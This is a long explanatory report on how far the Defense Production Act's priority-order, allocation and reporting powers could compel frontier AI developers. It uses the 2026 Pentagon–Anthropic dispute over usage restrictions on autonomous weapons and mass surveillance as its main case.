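# What the Defense Production Act can compel from frontier AI developers

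## What the Defense Production Act is and who can use it

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (50 U.S.C. 4501 and following; "the Act") is a U.S. federal law that gives the president power over private industry in the interest of national defense. The president can make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of its other customers, direct where scarce goods and services go, and require companies to hand over information. Past uses range from missile defense to hurricane relief, and agencies used the Act's ordering powers at least 73 times in response to Covid-19 between March 2020 and September 2021.

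Since 2023, the Act has also affected frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Biden administration used it to require reports from them, and the Trump administration threatened to use it to get a model on the Pentagon's terms. How much either could lawfully demand from an unwilling company depends on the Act's wording, which Congress chose before anyone sold such a model.

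### From the Korean War to three surviving titles

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after war broke out in Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023) traces the Act to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which let the executive branch regulate industry during the Second World War. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945, and the Truman administration wanted it back. The seven titles of the 1950 version let the president requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control credit, in addition to the powers that remain today.

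Congress let four titles of the Act lapse in 1953: Title II (requisition), Title IV (wages and prices), Title V (labor disputes) and Title VI (credit). It formally repealed them in 2009. Title II matters most for an AI developer because it let the government take a company's property outright. An official who wants to do that now needs some other law. A developer's lawyer can argue from this history that Congress withdrew the power to seize property, and that Title I should not be read to include it. The government's best answer is that Title I existed alongside Title II from the start, so the end of Title II did not narrow Title I.

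Title I is the compulsory part of what is left. Its section 101 (50 U.S.C. 4511), in the text of govinfo's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), contains two powers:

- The priorities power lets the president require a company to accept and perform contracts ahead of others when he thinks them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A contract or purchase order that carries such a government priority rating is a rated order.
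- The allocation power lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" and set the conditions. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2023 that no president had taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War.

The Act limits these powers. The priorities power does not cover employment contracts, so the government cannot use it to draft a developer's engineers. Wage and price controls require a joint resolution of Congress. The government can compel a company to help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities only if the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes the demand, and the designee cannot delegate that decision.

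Title III lets the government expand the supply of things the country's defense needs by offering loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments, which companies can turn down. For example, Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarizes a recent determination on petroleum that lets the Secretary of War buy from and finance projects that add production and refining capacity.

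Title VII contains the general provisions, including definitions, rules for voluntary agreements between companies, and the reporting power in section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555). Section 705 lets the government obtain information by survey, report, inspection or subpoena. Most of the Act has an expiry date, which Congress had moved 53 times by 2023.

### What an AI developer has, and what it sells

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through specialized chips, which adjust billions of numbers until the model gives useful answers. These numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has them can run or alter the model, so many frontier developers guard theirs closely. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly chips in data centers, needed to train and run a model. Developers often rent it from cloud companies, so an official who wants compute may have to deal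 with those companies.

Customers of these developers usually never receive the weights. They send requests over a network to servers that run the model and return the answers, and they pay by subscription or by the amount of text the model processes. This is closer to telephone service than to buying a machine, because customers have access only as long as the developer keeps the servers running. Government customers may get a separate installation. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that in June 2024 it became the first company to deploy frontier models in classified government networks.

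Usage restrictions are the developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with the model. For example, Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using its models to incite violence or to develop or design weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters. An order to waive a usage restriction is quite different from an order to change the model, because a lawyer can quickly remove a contract clause, but getting a model to stop refusing may take engineers and more training.

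### Whether the Act's definitions cover AI

Every use of the Act must meet the definition of "national defense" in section 702 (50 U.S.C. 4552). In the U.S. Code text on govinfo, the definition covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", homeland security, stockpiling, space, certain assistance to foreign nations and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Critical infrastructure may be "physical or cyber-based", so a program to protect the power grid from AI-assisted hacking would fit.

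Congress added space to the Act's definition of national defense in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure protection in 2003, and homeland security in 2009. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critical essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". That is a fair description of the civilian side. The growth matters less for a military AI contract, because the 1950 definition already covered the "operations and activities of the armed forces".

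The change can even support a narrow reading. The current text is about military *production* and *construction*, and an analyst who asks a chatbot questions isn't producing anything in the usual sense. The broad reading relies on the phrase "any directly related activity". It looks stronger than the narrow reading when the Pentagon wants a model to help develop weapons or supply its forces, but it is weaker if an official invokes the Act over AI's effects on consumers or jobs.

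Access to a model over a network fits most easily under "services". The term includes "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" several kinds of work, which since 2009 have included "other national defense programs and activities". Running a model for a defense program is such an effort. Before 2009, the government would have had to connect the access to an industrial resource, a critical technology item or the construction of a facility.

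The wording of the Act's definition of "critical technology" would allow a president to designate AI models, since the term "includes any technology designated by the President to be essential to the national defense". But the designation would give him less power than one might expect, because section 101 covers materials, services and facilities, and does not list critical technology. Work on a "critical technology item" does count as a service, and Title III money can go to such items. The Act defines these items as "materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology", so the designation's effect depends on what counts as "materials".

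That term includes raw materials, components, products and items of supply, together with "any technical information or services ancillary to the use" of them. AI chips are materials on any reading, but the text alone does not settle whether model weights are. On the broad reading, a trained model is a product like other software, and the word "includes" means the definition can cover things it does not list. On the narrow reading, the list covers only physical goods, and technical information counts only when it is ancillary to their use, as a machine's manual is. Model weights would then fall outside the definition because they are the main item, not an accessory to a physical good.

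Compute is easier to classify. A data center is a building, and "facilities" covers "all types of buildings", along with services relating to their use. The chips inside are materials. Rented processing time would qualify either as a service in its own right or as one relating to the use of the building.

### Who may act, and who must make which finding

The Act gives its powers to the president, who seldom uses them personally. President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of March 16, 2012 delegates most of them to cabinet officers. Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), a law firm's commentary, compares the order to an operating manual for the Act. In the 2012 text published by govinfo, the order divides the section 101 powers among six secretaries by type of resource. Agriculture has food, Energy has energy, Health and Human Services has health resources, Transportation has civil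 transportation, and Defense has water. Commerce has "all other materials, services, and facilities".

That list doesn't mention AI, so AI falls to Commerce along with everything else not listed. However, electricity for a data center counts as energy, and software that diagnoses patients might count as a health resource because the order's definition includes diagnostic services and equipment.

So the Pentagon has no section 101 power of its own over AI models and must use Commerce's. The executive order requires each secretary to issue regulations and to authorize other agencies to place priority ratings. Commerce did so in its Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 C.F.R. part 700; "the priorities regulation"). The Congressional Research Service reports that the Pentagon puts a rating in virtually every eligible contract for items under Commerce's jurisdiction. A rated order to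 an AI developer would therefore probably come from a Pentagon contracting office acting on Commerce's authority.

Before that order is good, certain officials have to make certain findings:

- **The program promotes the national defense.** The Secretary of Defense determines this in writing for military production and construction, space and directly related activities. The Secretary of Energy does so for energy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for all other national defense programs.
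- **The company is capable of performing the order.** Section 101 requires this finding. The executive order names no separate official for it, so it goes with the delegated power.
- **A material is scarce, critical and essential, and defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption and hardship in the civilian market.** The Act requires this only where the government wants to control a material's general distribution in that market. For anything in Commerce's field, the Secretary of Commerce makes the finding and the president must approve it.

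If the Pentagon wants a model for a weapons program, the Secretary of Defense must have made a written determination that covers the program before the contracting office can place a rated order under the priorities regulation. If the aim were instead to protect water systems from AI-assisted attacks, the determination would have to come from Homeland Security.

The requirement of a written determination, however, comes from the executive order. The Act requires only that the president deem the contract necessary or appropriate. A president can rewrite the order at any time, and under its last clause outsiders have no right to enforce it against the government. A developer therefore has a weaker complaint if this determination is missing than if a finding required by the statute is missing.

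The president delegates the reporting power differently. Each agency head who carries out delegated powers under the Act also receives the president's Title VII authorities for that purpose, including the power to issue subpoenas. An officer must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry.

President Trump amended Executive Order 13603 twice in 2026, both times on energy. The first change, Executive Order 14391 of March 13, appears in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026). It lets the Secretary of Energy act independently of Commerce in using the section 101(c) powers to maximize domestic energy supplies. The second, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) of September 8, adds the Secretary of the Interior and sends energy disputes between secretaries to the National Energy Dominance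 Council, in some cases jointly with the National Security Council.

Commerce's authority over "all other" services has not changed. The changes may affect AI developers indirectly, through their data centers' power supply. Covington expected that the March order could gradually move energy-related uses of the Act from Commerce to the Department of Energy.

### The Act and AI, 2023 to 2026

- **October 2023:** President Biden's executive order on AI invokes the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government.
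- **January 2024:** The reports are about to begin, and they are to include safety test results, according to Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes the Biden order on his first day back in office. His administration drops the duty to share test results, as América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto* recounts.
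- **February 24, 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatens to invoke the Act against Anthropic unless it accepts the Pentagon's terms by that Friday, Rozenshtein (2026) writes. The company is holding out against use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.
- **February 27, 2026:** On the day of the deadline the government turns to other measures. Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces that he is having the company designated a supply-chain risk, Harris and Cho report.

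## Placing a priority order with an AI developer

The priorities regulation sets out how the government uses its priorities power under section 101(a). Its current text, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), uses aircraft, radar sets and semiconductors as examples. But it also covers services, so an order for access to an AI model would follow the same steps as an order for a radar set.

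### The program and the order

Every rated order has to support an approved program, meaning one with a written national defense determination. Schedule I of the regulation lists these programs and gives each a symbol, such as A1 for aircraft, A5 for weapons, A7 for electronic and communications equipment, and N7 for the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. No symbol is specific to AI, so an official who wants to order a model has to tie it to one of the listed programs. This shouldn't be hard for the Pentagon, because its list includes a "Miscellaneous" program, C9. The program's written determination still has to cover the model's intended use.

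Commerce has authorized five agencies to place priority ratings on orders: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the system, says in *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)* that Commerce can authorize others case by case, including companies and operators of critical infrastructure. These buyers also need a national defense determination. A power company could therefore ask for permission to place a rated order for a model that helps defend its network.

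The order must contain four things:

- a priority rating, which combines the level of priority with the program symbol, such as DO-A7
- a required delivery date or dates
- the signature of someone authorized to sign rated orders for the buyer
- a statement that this is a rated order certified for national defense use and that the recipient must follow the priorities regulation

A delivery date is harder to set for an AI service than for a shipment of radios, because access to a model runs for months and the customer's use of it varies. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as dates. If a buyer has a general contract and calls for supplies from time to time, the regulation requires a delivery date on each purchase order, and each order counts as rated only from the day the supplier receives it. A Pentagon office with a general agreement for model access would therefore have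 to issue purchase orders with delivery dates before it could claim priority.

The buyer can also add a rating to a contract the developer has already signed. The developer must give the contract priority from the day it receives the change. An amendment that significantly alters the delivery schedule of an already rated contract counts as a new rated order, which the developer accepts or rejects under the usual rules.

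Buyers may not use a rating to get delivery earlier than they need it, or to get more than they need, unless the supplier sells only in larger quantities. An agency that needs 20 units of capacity can't use a rating to reserve 50 in case demand grows.

### Ratings and deadlines

Rated orders have two priority levels, DO and DX. DO orders take precedence over unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. All DO orders rank equally, so a DO order for weapons doesn't outrank one for hurricane relief. The Congressional Research Service reports that only a few programs receive a DX rating in practice. Commerce can also issue a directive requiring a particular company to take or refrain from an action. A directive takes precedence over all orders, including DX orders, unless the directive states otherwise.

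The developer must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days of receiving it, and a DX order within 10. If it rejects the order, it must give reasons. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic an ordinary DO order on the day of Hegseth's threat, the company would have had until mid-March to answer, instead of the three days it was given.

An emergency preparedness order can set a much shorter deadline for replying, which the order must state. The minimum is six hours after receipt if the order responds to a hazard that has occurred, and 12 hours if it prepares for an imminent one. The regulation defines a hazard as an emergency or disaster with a natural, accidental or "man-caused" origin. A cyberattack serious enough to be an emergency could therefore justify an order that gives an AI developer six hours to reply.

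### When the developer must or may reject the order

A company must generally accept every rated order it receives. There is less precedent for this requirement than for the duty to put an existing government contract first. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the two and describes the first, compelled contracting, as largely untested.

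The exceptions are in section 700.13 of the regulation. Paragraph (b) lists four situations in which the company *must* reject the order as placed:

- **(b)(1):** It can't fill the order by the required date. It must tell the buyer the earliest date on which it can deliver, and offer to accept on that basis. A conflict with unrated or lower-rated orders that it has already accepted is not a sufficient reason.
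- **(b)(2):** The order is a DO order, and filling it on time would interfere with a DO or DX order that the company has already accepted. It must offer the earliest date otherwise possible.
- **(b)(3):** The order is a DX order, and filling it on time would interfere with a DX order that the company has already accepted. Again, it must offer the earliest date otherwise possible.
- **(b)(4):** Several rated orders of equal priority arrive on the same day and the company can't fill them all. It must accept those it can fill, starting with the earliest delivery dates, and offer later dates for the rest.

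Paragraph (c) lists five situations in which the company *may* reject the order, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

- **(c)(1):** The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- **(c)(2):** The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- **(c)(3):** The order is for something that the company makes, acquires or provides only for its own use, and the company has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or the portion of production that it sold in those two years, whichever is greater.
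- **(c)(4):** The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply when the buyer is the U.S. government.
- **(c)(5):** Accepting or performing the order would violate another regulation, order or official action that Commerce has issued under the Act or under the Selective Service Act and related statutes.

The grounds in paragraph (b) mostly affect timing. A developer that is short of capacity has to offer another date, so it can postpone the order but not refuse it. Only paragraph (c) allows an outright refusal, and none of its grounds covers an objection to how the buyer will use the product. A developer that doesn't want its model used in weapons would have to recast that objection, most likely as a term of sale or a service it doesn't perform.

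Both paragraphs begin "Unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so Commerce can direct a company to accept a priority order even when one of these grounds for rejection applies. Section 700.13 doesn't require Commerce to make any finding first, and sets no test for when Commerce should do this.

A developer still has some protection. Only Commerce can override a rejection, so a Pentagon contracting officer whose order is rejected has to persuade Commerce to step in. Commerce also can't waive the Act's own conditions, including the requirement that the company be capable of performing the contract.

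Section 700.54 also helps the developer. It covers special priorities assistance, the service through which Commerce and other agencies sort out problems with rated orders. It gives examples of when officials may decline to help, including when a buyer is trying to overcome "a supplier's regularly established terms of sale or conditions of doing business". A developer could cite this example to show that overriding its terms would be unusual. But the section lets officials decide whether to refuse, so the developer would have a harder time using it to show that Commerce lacks the power to override those terms.

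### What the buyer pays

A company may not discriminate against rated orders, for instance by charging higher prices or imposing different terms than it would for comparable unrated orders. This stops a developer from nominally accepting a rated order while setting the price too high for the government to buy.

Companies do not have to reduce prices for rated orders or give them better terms than comparable unrated orders, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), the latest amendments to most of these rules. The rate a bank pays for a given amount of model use is therefore the natural starting point for a Pentagon office buying the same amount.

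Most disputes would probably be about the word "comparable", which the regulation doesn't define. Large customers often negotiate their own prices for AI services, so there may be no single market rate. A developer could reasonably argue that it may charge more for a separate installation on a classified network because that costs more to run than ordinary access. Its argument would be weaker if it charged the Pentagon extra for the same access it sells to everyone else.

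### Putting the order first

A company with a rated order has to schedule its work to deliver by the required date, but it has to change its schedule only if it would otherwise miss that date. If it has enough capacity for every order, the rating does not affect other customers.

When capacity is short, rated orders go first, even if the company has to divert goods that are already in production or ready for delivery to someone else. If two accepted orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery or performance date goes first. If the dates are the same, the company gives preference to the order it received first. A company that discovers it will be late must notify the customer immediately, explain why and give a new date.

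The chips that answer customers' requests can often also do training or research, so an AI developer could serve the government by slowing its own projects, without reducing service to its paying customers. A manufacturer may not have that option. The scheduling rules don't prevent the developer from choosing to slow its own projects, because they require on-time delivery to the rated buyer but don't specify how to divide the lost capacity among everyone else.

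Customers who lose capacity in this way can't expect to recover damages. Under section 700.90, a company is not liable for damages or penalties for acts that result from complying with the regulation, even if a court later finds the rule or order invalid. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the similar protection in the Act does not give contractors blanket immunity from claims by injured third parties.

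### Passing the rating to a cloud provider

A developer that needs something from a supplier to fill a rated order must place a rated order for it. eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* gives the example of a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system, which must use the same DO-A3 rating to buy the semiconductors. The same requirement applies to each supplier down the chain. Each order needs the four elements described above.

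The duty covers services other than employment contracts, so it extends to processing time that a developer rents from a cloud company. A developer may leave the rating off small purchases if it can get timely delivery without one. The limit for these purchases is $125,000 or half the federal simplified acquisition threshold, whichever is greater.

The rules for buying chips differ from those for renting time on them. The regulation defines production equipment to include capital equipment used in "furnishing services" that costs at least $2,500 a unit and should last more than a year. The chips in AI data centers cost far more than that, and they appear to fit the definition when a developer uses them to serve customers. A company needs specific permission from Commerce or another authorized agency to place a rated order for production equipment, or for most items for expanding a plant.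 An order for model access therefore doesn't automatically give the developer priority in buying new chips or building a data center.

The rules also apply to deliveries between affiliates and between divisions of one company. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and runs its own cloud business. If its AI division needed cloud capacity for a rated order, the rules would apply to its request to the cloud division.

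Ratings have no legal authority outside the United States, so a developer that rents capacity in Norway would depend on its supplier's cooperation. The Pentagon has arrangements with Norway and more than a dozen other countries under which it can request priority delivery.

### An invented example: 100 units of capacity

Suppose a developer has 100 units of inference capacity, which it uses to run its trained model and answer requests. It has sold 95 units under unrated contracts, and five are unsold. It has no other chips to draw on.

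The Pentagon sends a DO order for 20 units starting June 1. The developer is 15 units short because it has already sold those units to unrated customers, but those sales don't entitle it to reject the order. It accepts, and on June 1 it cuts those customers from 95 units to 80. It could reduce every account by about 16 percent, or end some contracts and leave others untouched.

The Pentagon then sends a DX order for 10 units from July 1. The developer can fill both orders by taking 10 more units from its unrated customers, so the DO buyer keeps its units even though DX outranks DO. The regulation gives a similar example of a DX order arriving after a DO order, in which the company doesn't have to change the earlier order if it can meet both dates.

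| | Unrated customers | DO order | DX order | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the orders | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| From June 1 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| From July 1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The DO buyer would lose capacity only if the DX order were too large to fill from the unrated customers' share. A DX order for 90 units would leave 10 for the DO buyer and none for anyone else. If the Pentagon's 90-unit order were rated DO instead, the developer would have to reject it for that date, because the first DO order leaves only 80 units available. It would also have to offer the earliest date on which it could supply all 90.

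The order the cloud provider receives depends on how the developer finds the capacity. If the 100 units already run on rented servers, the developer would put a DO rating on the rental of 20 units and a DX rating on the rental of 10. If the cloud provider then runs short, only those 30 units have priority, because a supplier may give preferential treatment only to the rated part of an order.

The developer might prefer to keep all its existing customers and rent another 25 units. It would send the cloud company a DO order for 15 units and a DX order for 10. If the cloud company had no spare capacity, it would have to take the 25 units from its own unrated customers, who might include rival AI developers.

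It is unclear whether the developer may use a rating to get the extra 25 units. The regulation requires it to use ratings for what it needs to fill the government's orders and forbids using them to get more. One reading is that the developer needs the extra units because it has sold its own, and the other is that it doesn't need them because it could first cut off its unrated customers. The cloud company could ask Commerce for assistance, which can include determining whether a rated order is valid.

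### How often agencies use rated orders

Rated orders are routine in defense contracting. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) counts over 300,000 uses of Title I a year by the Pentagon alone. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for the armed forces, reports in *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* that it manages over 300,000 rated orders.

Civilian agencies use rated orders less often, mostly in emergencies. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 rated orders and contracts between August 25 and November 30, 2017, after a series of hurricanes. These included contracts to build housing and restore electrical systems. In April 2020, the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators.

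These figures are good evidence that the procedure works, but weaker evidence of what happens when a company doesn't want the contract. The Pentagon rates virtually all of its eligible contracts, so many of the orders must go to companies that wanted them.

There is less evidence of priority orders for software. Rozenshtein writes that the government regularly uses its priority power to buy software and IT services, though he names no particular contract. Baker suggested in 2021 that the government might put its own needs first in access to cloud computing, either generally or in a crisis, but this was only a proposal. The Pentagon routinely uses priority ratings, so some of its contracts with AI developers may already carry one.

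### What a priority order doesn't give the buyer

A rated order gives the government an earlier place in the queue for something the developer sells. For an AI company, Rozenshtein describes this as priority access to the same product other customers get. The order doesn't entitle the government to a more capable model or a lower price.

A priority order also doesn't give the buyer control of the developer's remaining capacity. In the example above, the Pentagon has a claim to 30 units but can't decide who gets the other 70. The developer can sell those to a foreign company or a critic of the Pentagon if other laws allow it. An official who wants to decide who else may use the model needs a different power, such as a directive or the allocation power.

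A purchase of access to the model doesn't include its weights. The developer would have grounds to reject an order for the weights, or for a version of the model it doesn't offer, because a company may reject orders for items it doesn't supply or keeps for its own use. An ordinary rated order also doesn't remove the developer's usage restrictions, and whether these count as "regularly established terms of sale" is open to dispute.

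A simple priority order would have been of little use in February 2026, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude and Hegseth wanted the same model on different terms. Rozenshtein notes that the government's right to go first was not at issue.

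## Demanding model access without the developer's usage restrictions

### From contract talks to an ultimatum

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These facts are undisputed in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

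Anthropic had always applied both restrictions to its Pentagon work, although its terms there were looser than its commercial terms in other ways. By January 2026, the Pentagon terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

Hegseth made the demand general policy on January 9, 2026, in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Procurement officials had 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. These instructions were for Pentagon staff, so they couldn't force a company to sign a contract, and Hegseth didn't mention the Act.

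From December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary of War Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language without settling the two exclusions. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree to all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from defense work, or he might invoke the Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

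News reports differed on what an order under the Act would contain. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) describes a threat to use the software whether or not the company agreed, which would require only new usage terms. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*, a senior defense official describes forcing Anthropic to adapt the model, which could mean retraining it. Rozenshtein thought a demand for new terms was more likely.

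Amodei refused on February 26. He offered to help the military move to another provider and to keep Claude available in the meantime on the terms Anthropic had proposed. The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated the ultimatum without mentioning the Act. According to the Associated Press, he wrote that the Pentagon would end the partnership and deem the company a supply-chain risk if Anthropic didn't agree by 5:01 p.m. on Friday.

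According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Hegseth announced that designation on February 27, a district court set it aside in August under one statute, and an appeals court upheld it in September under another.

The government never issued an order under the Act to get the terms it wanted, in February or the months that followed. In October, Harris and Cho listed the government's other measures against Anthropic, including export controls on two models from June 12 to June 30, but no such order. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael was still complaining about Anthropic's terms of service on CNBC on November 20.

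The Act might have been easier to use after the break. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. An order to keep supplying Claude on the existing terms would have raised few of the problems below. But Amodei had already offered to keep supplying it, so the government had little need for one.

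### Why each side wouldn't give way

The Pentagon maintained that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, the Associated Press reports. It objected to letting a supplier decide the matter. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 4 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, a commander might have to wait for a company's permission during an operation.

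Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A legal commentary on Mondaq bases its argument on democratic accountability. It says the military answers to Congress, the courts and its chain of command, and an AI company's contract should not add another authority.

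Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and gave a different reason for each exclusion. It excluded surveillance because it thought existing law gave too little protection. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore permit much of what worried him.

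He objected to using today's models in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved because he considered the models too unreliable, though he allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon hadn't accepted.

A court might treat these two restrictions differently. A limit based on reliability resembles a manufacturer's warning about what its machine can safely do, so a judge might accept it as part of the product. The surveillance exclusion depends more on a view of what the law should forbid, and a government lawyer would call that a policy choice for Congress.

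### What the order would change

If the government demanded the same model, with the same weights, and removed only the two exclusions, only the contract would change on the Pentagon's systems. The Northern District of California describes the restrictions on Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. An officer who typed in a prohibited request would get the same kind of answer before and after the order, but after it the request would no longer breach the contract.

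Deleting a clause that restricts use wouldn't prevent every refusal by the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. An agency with that problem needs the developer to supply a different version of the model or train it further, which is a separate and legally harder demand than deleting the clause.

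The government would also have to specify which restrictions it wanted to remove. In his November interview, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, describing more restrictions than the two exclusions in the court record. An order for "any lawful use" would cover all of them.

The Pentagon knew about the restrictions when it signed its existing contract with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million over two years. A priority rating on that contract would have left the restrictions in place, so the government needed either a new contract that Anthropic had to accept or an allocation.

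### The same product on other terms

Under the priorities power, the Pentagon would send Anthropic a rated order for Claude with an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic would probably reject the order on the grounds that it conflicts with its terms of sale and is for a service it doesn't perform. If Commerce overrode the rejection, Anthropic would have to rely on the Act itself to contest the order.

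The government would argue that Claude without the exclusions is the same product, and that the power to make a company accept a contract covers the contract's terms. If a company could defeat an order by insisting on its own conditions, it could turn almost any compulsory order into a negotiation.

A developer's best textual reply is that section 101(a) lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", and priority is about who gets served first. Deleting the ban on surveillance wouldn't get Claude to the Pentagon any sooner, so the developer could argue that the deletion is unrelated to the purpose for which Congress allowed compulsion.

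The developer would also say that its restrictions are part of the service. Anthropic could point out that its terms for the Pentagon had always contained both exclusions, so it had never offered the military the service Hegseth was demanding. In this view, Claude without restrictions is a new product, and the Act doesn't clearly let the government compel a company to provide one. According to Rozenshtein, agencies including the Federal Emergency Management Agency have taken the broader view that companies must accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make. Baker, the former military appeals judge who proposed updating the Act in 2021, thinks Congress would have needed to state such a requirement clearly.

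Whether a restriction counts as part of the service may depend on who runs the model. Suppose a company charters helicopters with its own pilots and won't fly in icy weather. An order to fly in ice would require it to provide a service it doesn't offer. If the company instead sells a helicopter under a contract that forbids flying in ice, an order to drop that clause wouldn't change the helicopter.

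A model on the developer's servers is more like the charter, because the developer handles every request, while Claude on the Pentagon's systems is more like the sale, which helps the government. Anthropic could answer that it relied on the contract because it had given up technical control. Claude's commercial version has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, but the version for national security customers only records risk scores that Anthropic can't see. This explains why the clause mattered to the company, but it doesn't make the model a different product.

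Two other arguments for the developer are weaker. The commentary on Mondaq argues that removing safety measures produces a fundamentally different system, because developers build those measures in through training. That is a good argument against an order to retrain Claude, but an order that only removes a contract clause does not change the training. A defense consultant suggested to Axios that the Act speeds up commercially available products, not custom software for sensitive government work. But the regulation's examples include military goods such as radar sets, so a product is not exempt just because it is custom.

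### Are usage restrictions "regularly established terms of sale"?

Anthropic has a strong claim that its two exclusions are regularly established, because they predate the dispute and the Pentagon worked under them for about two years.

It is harder to say whether the usage restrictions are "terms of sale". Read broadly, the phrase includes every condition on which a company sells. A narrower reading, based on the next words in the regulation, "or payment", covers only commercial terms such as price, credit and delivery.

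The regulation's section on special priorities assistance gives the narrow reading some support. It refers to a supplier's "conditions of doing business" as well as its terms of sale, but the ground for rejection doesn't mention conditions of doing business. A government lawyer could argue that a ban on certain uses is such a condition, and that Commerce chose not to let companies reject orders over them. Anthropic's lawyer could reply that the two phrases overlap, and that software companies commonly sell licenses that limit use. The wording slightly favors the narrow reading but doesn't settle the question.

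The Pentagon might also argue that the industry's terms should govern. By late February, other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because the assistance section refers to the supplier's own terms, and a rule based on industry practice would let a company's competitors decide what it must sell.

If a developer already gives some government customers looser terms, its case is weaker, but how much weaker depends on which terms it has loosened. Anthropic relaxed many restrictions for national security customers and offered to relax more during the talks. The Pentagon could argue that a policy the company rewrites for each customer isn't regular. It makes more sense to consider each restriction separately, because a shop that haggles over prices but never gives credit still has a regular rule about credit.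 Anthropic bargained over most of its policy but kept the same two exclusions.

A developer has a much weaker case for keeping the disputed restriction if it has waived it for another customer. If it lets an intelligence agency use the model for a purpose it forbids to the Pentagon, it already provides the service the Pentagon wants. It also faces the rules against discriminating among customers and against giving a rated order worse terms than a comparable unrated one. It would have to show that the two customers aren't comparable, for example because the agency uses the model for a narrower task with closer human review.

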